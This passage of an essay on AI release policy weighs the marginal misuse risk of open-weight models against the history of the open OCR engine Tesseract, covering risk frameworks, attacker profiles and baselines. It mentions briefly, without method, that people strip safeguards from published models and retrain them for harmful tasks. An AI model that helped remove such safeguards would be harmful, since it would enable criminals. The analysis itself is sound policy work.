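Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. They expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced organisations, because running and retraining such models takes expensive hardware and expertise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also says that open release can make misuse easier for these organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts more weight on motive. It says that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards,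 but that highly motivated criminals have a reason and sometimes the skill.

But the benefit can spread to less capable attackers. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also quickly becomes cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

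These three works make arguments about who could gain, but none measures who has gained. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they specify six things before testing a model: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

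Zhang's list shows that the two kinds of evidence involve very different attackers. OpenAI imagined someone with a million-dollar computing budget and the expertise to retrain a model, whereas the extortionist Anthropic described needed only a cover story and access to a commercial product. A test designed for the first attacker can miss what the second gains, which is mostly the ability to do a team's work alone.

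Such a person would probably choose an open model less to save money than to avoid the risk of being banned or reported to the police, and to keep the stolen files off another company's servers. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The $39 saving would matter little to someone demanding $75,000.

In document crime, general-purpose models probably most help small operators who already have stolen files but can't afford analysts. A big gang can pay people to read the files, although a model would still save it money. A casual wrongdoer usually has no files to read. This inference from costs could be wrong if models become good enough at breaking into networks to supply the files as well.

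Defenders gain from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

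Papadatos seems closer to the truth about invoice fraud. A company could use an open model to flag any incoming letter that announces new bank details. But a thief writes to thousands of customers and needs only a few who haven't set up such a check.

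## Theory: what a release adds, and when a precedent carries over

Whether a release helps thieves more than their victims depends on what each could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that comparison into a procedure for judging marginal risk. They designed it for general-purpose models with public weights, but it also works for a component such as Tesseract.

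### Six steps, applied to one threat

The procedure borrows from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without the open model;
3. describe the defences that exist without it;
4. look for evidence that the open model adds risk, given those defences;
5. ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk;
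6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They say the six are not enough on their own to show that open models add risk, but stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong.

In their two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could search their own systems with the same methods. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model tuned to one person lets people without any skill produce them, and nobody can withdraw the model. Estimates of marginal risk go out of date as models and defences change. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold, since an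 open model has now turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

The best-documented threat involving Tesseract is the theft of secrets from images. The attackers are a small team who can write and spread Windows malware but have no OCR specialists. They want to find screenshots of cryptocurrency recovery phrases among the thousands of pictures on each infected computer.

Without Tesseract, such a team could still have stolen wallet files and passwords, or uploaded every picture to its own server and searched them there.

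Tesseract did not weaken the existing defences, which were much the same whichever OCR engine the thieves used. Antivirus programs try to catch the malware, and some wallets warn people not to take screenshots. Phones ask the user before an app can see the photo gallery, but a Windows program can normally open any picture its user can. These defences were weak, as the thieves' success in infecting computers suggests.

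The evidence that Tesseract added risk is TesseractStealer. Tesseract probably saved TesseractStealer's developers some programming and bandwidth, which is a real but small addition to the risk.

Defenders could respond with fairly little effort. A wallet could block screenshots while it displays the recovery phrase. A security program could scan its user's pictures with OCR and warn about any that contain such a phrase, and Tesseract would be good enough for this. Neither measure would stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, and nobody has measured how many people would act on the warning.

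All of this assumes that the substitutes available in 2024 would have existed without HP's release, and that investigators haven't missed many earlier cases. On the available evidence, the marginal risk for this threat is low, and the fourth step is the least certain.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't anticipate threats that nobody has thought of. Tesseract shows how serious that limit is. An analyst who completed all six steps in 2005 would have missed this threat, because Bitcoin did not exist until 2009. The procedure also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so HP could not have used it to decide whether benefits such as the Panama Papers investigation outweighed a little help for thieves.

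### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Publication can help both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines which side gains more. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back for several months in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws once the vendor has had time to fix them.

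According to Shevlane and Dafoe, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if it draws more people into finding a remedy, and if that remedy works and spreads easily.

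Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a complete fix in weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks don't meet them. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in each building.

OCR gives different results for its three best-studied uses.

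| Use | Attackers in the Goldilocks zone | Remedy | How the remedy spreads | Who gained more from Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving text CAPTCHAs | Programmers who can't train a classifier | A new kind of test | Each site changes its own page | Attackers, on weak tests |
| Hiding spam in pictures | Spammers who test pictures against a filter | Filters that use several kinds of evidence | Mail servers install an update | Unclear |
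| Stealing recovery phrases | Malware developers without their own OCR | Keeping phrases out of pictures | Millions of people change a habit | Attackers, slightly |

The result for spam is unclear because spammers and the people filtering spam already had what they needed before Tesseract was released. Spammers could also test their pictures against the filter, which is an example of what Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability, where knowledge meant for defence helps attackers.

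The theft of recovery phrases most resembles the problem that Shevlane and Dafoe expect from AI in general. They argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than code. In their example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Invoice fraud is similar, because a customer reasonably trusts a letter that quotes the right invoice number and amount.

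Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue this without measuring any misuse, and they leave out publication's benefits beyond security. The history of OCR supports their reasoning about remedies, but it also suggests that a poor remedy matters less when the publication gives attackers little help.

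### Small additions that compound

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask which publication decision they would want the whole field to make. They deliberately exclude from the balance an argument researchers often give, that their own publication makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing or because earlier work has already revealed most of it.

That reply leads to the main objection to marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each release looks acceptable. If every release raised harm by 5%, fifteen releases would more than double it.

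The choice of baseline can hide this growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently. With the second baseline, each new model may seem safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" but also notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

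Another objection is moral. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everyone's lives at risk. The post adds that making this excuse undermines cooperation, since developers should agree not to build anything that poses an unacceptable risk.

Tesseract's apparent effect does depend heavily on the baseline. The table takes a malware developer who wants to build OCR into a Windows program.

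| Baseline | What the developer would otherwise use | What Tesseract adds |
|---|---|---|
| Products on sale in 2005 | A commercial developer's kit at $1,500 to $4,500, or a stolen copy | Up to that price, and no need to deal with a vendor |
| Free engines in early 2006 | GOCR or Ocrad | Much better reading of scans, perhaps little improvement on screenshots |
| Tools available in 2024 | A module of his own, or OCR on his own server | Some programming and bandwidth |

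Many modest improvements made free and open OCR much more capable over the same period. The cost of reading a million pages also fell about a thousandfold, from $100,000 before the release to $97 with a current open model. Cheaper computers explain some of the fall, and no single release explains the rest. An analyst who compared each version of Tesseract only with the previous one would have missed a change that large.

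Tesseract's history shows that gains in ability build on earlier gains, but it is much weaker evidence that misuse grows the same way. The known cases of malware reading text in images are recent, and the value of cryptocurrency recovery phrases explains their timing better than improvements in OCR do.

There is also a limit to how much cheaper reading can help a criminal. Suppose a document fraud costs $10,000: $4,000 to get the documents, $1,000 to read them, $2,000 to interpret them and $3,000 to act on them. Four releases that each halve the cost of reading would bring the total down to about $9,060, and further releases of this kind could save at most about another $60. If four releases each halved the cost of all four steps, the total would fall to $625, and further releases could keep lowering it.

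Successive releases of narrow components can thus eventually stop adding to what a misuser can do, while successive general-purpose models may keep adding to it. A component that reads text can help more when reading is most of the work, as it is for someone searching two million stolen pictures for a few valuable ones.

Those who judge releases by marginal risk can fairly reply that the baseline has moved. In 2005 anyone could buy FineReader. If HP had kept Tesseract private, thieves would still have had FineReader, while volunteers writing spam filters would have been left with GOCR. Similarly, if thousands of people have already downloaded a strong open model, a developer who withholds a weaker one protects hardly anyone. Ignoring the baseline would mean blaming each new model for harm that people could do without it.

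The reply is right about a single decision, but it doesn't settle what developers should do as a group. A developer who publishes second can truthfully say that little will change, but only because someone else published first. If each developer expects the others to publish, all of them can reason this way.

Total risk may not stay constant either. *GovAI's Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that when companies relax their safeguards because competitors have done so, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Harm from bad health advice, for example, is likely to grow with the number of users. An open model that is no more capable than its rivals could likewise add to misuse if it is easier to install or works better in a particular language.

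An assessment should therefore use both baselines. The current one shows what this release would change, and a fixed, earlier one shows the combined effect of all releases since then.

### How one framework uses the comparison

The risk framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 makes comparison with a baseline part of the decision to release. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai. Z.ai publishes open models, so it has an interest in where the limits are set.

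Under this framework, a developer compares a new model with existing tools and closed models. The comparison should cover both how the model behaves on release and what a well-resourced attacker could make it do by retraining the weights. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and community.

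Tse and colleagues accept the warning about compounding. They tell developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release, but do not say how large a shift should count. They also sort models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

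If releases were judged by how far they lag behind the leading systems, Tesseract would have passed easily, and rightly, because criminals could already use the better commercial programs unobserved. That lag is a poorer guide to risk now that the leading developers monitor their users.

The closed models also keep improving. Open models trail them by only a few months, so a model that counts as "well below" the best next year may be more capable than anything available today. Under a rule based on distance from the best models, it would then get light checks, even though a model that capable would need the heaviest ones today. Periodic review could correct this if developers compare the model with those available at a fixed past date as well as with its current rivals.

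### Arguing from open-source software

The case for treating open models like open-source software starts from that software's record. In an open letter of July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken companies' closed versions of Unix. He also argued that outside scrutiny makes open software more secure. Kapoor and colleagues list a 2023 statement by Mozilla, maker of the open-source browser Firefox, among the works arguing that public weights promote competition, research and transparency. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was more cautious. In a 2024 report, it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and advised the government to keep watching for risks.

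*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate (2024)* notes that armed forces also rely on open code. Open-source software appears in more than 96% of civil and military codebases, and AI-powered F-16 fighters run on Kubernetes, an open program for managing other software. The paper adds that the predicted catastrophes "have not yet come into clear view", and raises the question of whether Chinese models would replace American ones.

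Others argue that model developers are only one line of defence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists social media platforms that can moderate content, security companies that can fix flaws, and suppliers that can control the ingredients of weapons. A bank could guard against invoice fraud by checking that the account name matches the company the customer means to pay. This would stop many fraudulent payments, whichever tool the thief used to write the letters.

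Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that the record of open-source software doesn't carry over to the most capable models. They agree that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for software and for most AI development so far. But they see a "disanalogy" in that attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and train it to do new things, while defenders often can't find the source of a fault or fully repair it.

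Seger and colleagues also point out that users have a reason to install an ordinary software update because it usually improves the program for them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version. They conclude that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and recommend staged release or controlled access for researchers instead. Kapoor and colleagues counted Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks among the six incomplete analyses because it did not show how much open models add to an existing threat.

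The two sides often use "security" to mean different things. Linux's good security record mostly concerns flaws in Linux, which outsiders can find and fix before an attacker exploits them. It provides little evidence about people using properly working software to harm others. Tesseract is a better precedent for misuse because TesseractStealer did not exploit a bug in it. The engine worked as designed when it read the victims' screenshots, so more scrutiny of the code would not have helped them.

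These writers don't rely on OCR for their own comparisons. Their main examples are operating systems, security tools, Photoshop and physical locks.

More recent work has moved away from arguing over openness in general. *Beyond the Binary* proposes sharing capable models under suitable conditions and restricting access where there is a credible threat of misuse. Some people from the two sides now work together. Seger and Bommasani co-wrote the paper on open technical problems with Casper and colleagues, and they and Kapoor helped write the report in which Bengio and colleagues warn about compounding.

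Meta has also come to decide model by model. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company might have to be selective about what it open-sources because of the risks of more advanced AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). He argued for openness again in a manifesto in August 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*). A few weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of its next model, Muse Spark 1.3. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, because its exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

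In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026). But Meta wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). If Meta believed the Linux precedent applied to every model, it would have no safety reason to withhold Muse Wonder's weights, although it might have a commercial one.

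### Where the precedent holds

The table compares Tesseract in 2006 with today's narrow page readers, such as LightOnOCR-2, and with open general-purpose models. "Holds" means the software resembles Tesseract closely enough in that respect for Tesseract's history to be a useful guide.

| Property | Tesseract in 2006 | Narrow page readers today | Open general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Better programs on sale, and typists | Holds: many readers of similar quality | Weakens: the best substitutes have supervision |
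| Breadth of tasks | One | Holds: still one | Fails: many, including some that nobody has tested |
| Steps covered | Reading | Holds: reading | Fails: some of the work in all four |
| Safeguards lost | None existed | Holds: usually none to remove | Fails: users can remove refusals and filters |
| Ease of adaptation | New fonts and languages | Weakens: retraining can add related skills | Fails: retraining can add harmful skills |
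| Recall | Impossible | Holds | Holds, but mistakes can cost more |
| Monitoring | None, as with rival programs | Mostly holds: some rivals are online services | Fails: closed rivals can watch for abuse |
| Worst plausible harm | Theft, surveillance and censorship | Holds: much the same | Fails: may include serious attacks on networks |

The strongest reason to apply the precedent to general-purpose models is that criminals have substitutes, since other open models offer much the same abilities without supervision. The precedent is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because a criminal's only alternative is then a closed model whose developer might notice the misuse.

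The more uses a component has, the harder it is to assess its risk in advance. HP could have listed most of Tesseract's uses in 2005 by asking what people might want to read, though it would still have missed recovery phrases. The developer of a general-purpose model would also have to ask what people might want to write, plan or program.

The original Tesseract and general-purpose models differ in what adaptation can change, as well as in what it costs. However much someone retrained the original Tesseract, it would still only turn pictures into characters. Retraining a general-purpose model can change which requests it refuses and make it better at a particular crime. Page readers are in between, because some, such as OvisOCR3, still follow instructions.

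No developer can recall any of this software, but the risk of a permanent release depends on how much harm the software could do. Tesseract's history shows that such a release can be tolerable when the worst outcomes are limited and defenders have time to adapt, but it can't show that one is safe when a model might let one person attack many company networks at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model can run on a desktop Mac, where neither Meta nor a hosting company would see how its owner used it.

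The conclusions about text-recognition software don't extend to every narrow tool. Seger and colleagues cite an experiment showing that ordinary drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons. Like Tesseract, that software does one step, but few people can do that step themselves. Almost anyone can read a page, and in 2006 a criminal with too many pages to read could buy a program or hire a typist, which is easier than hiring a chemist to design a new poison.
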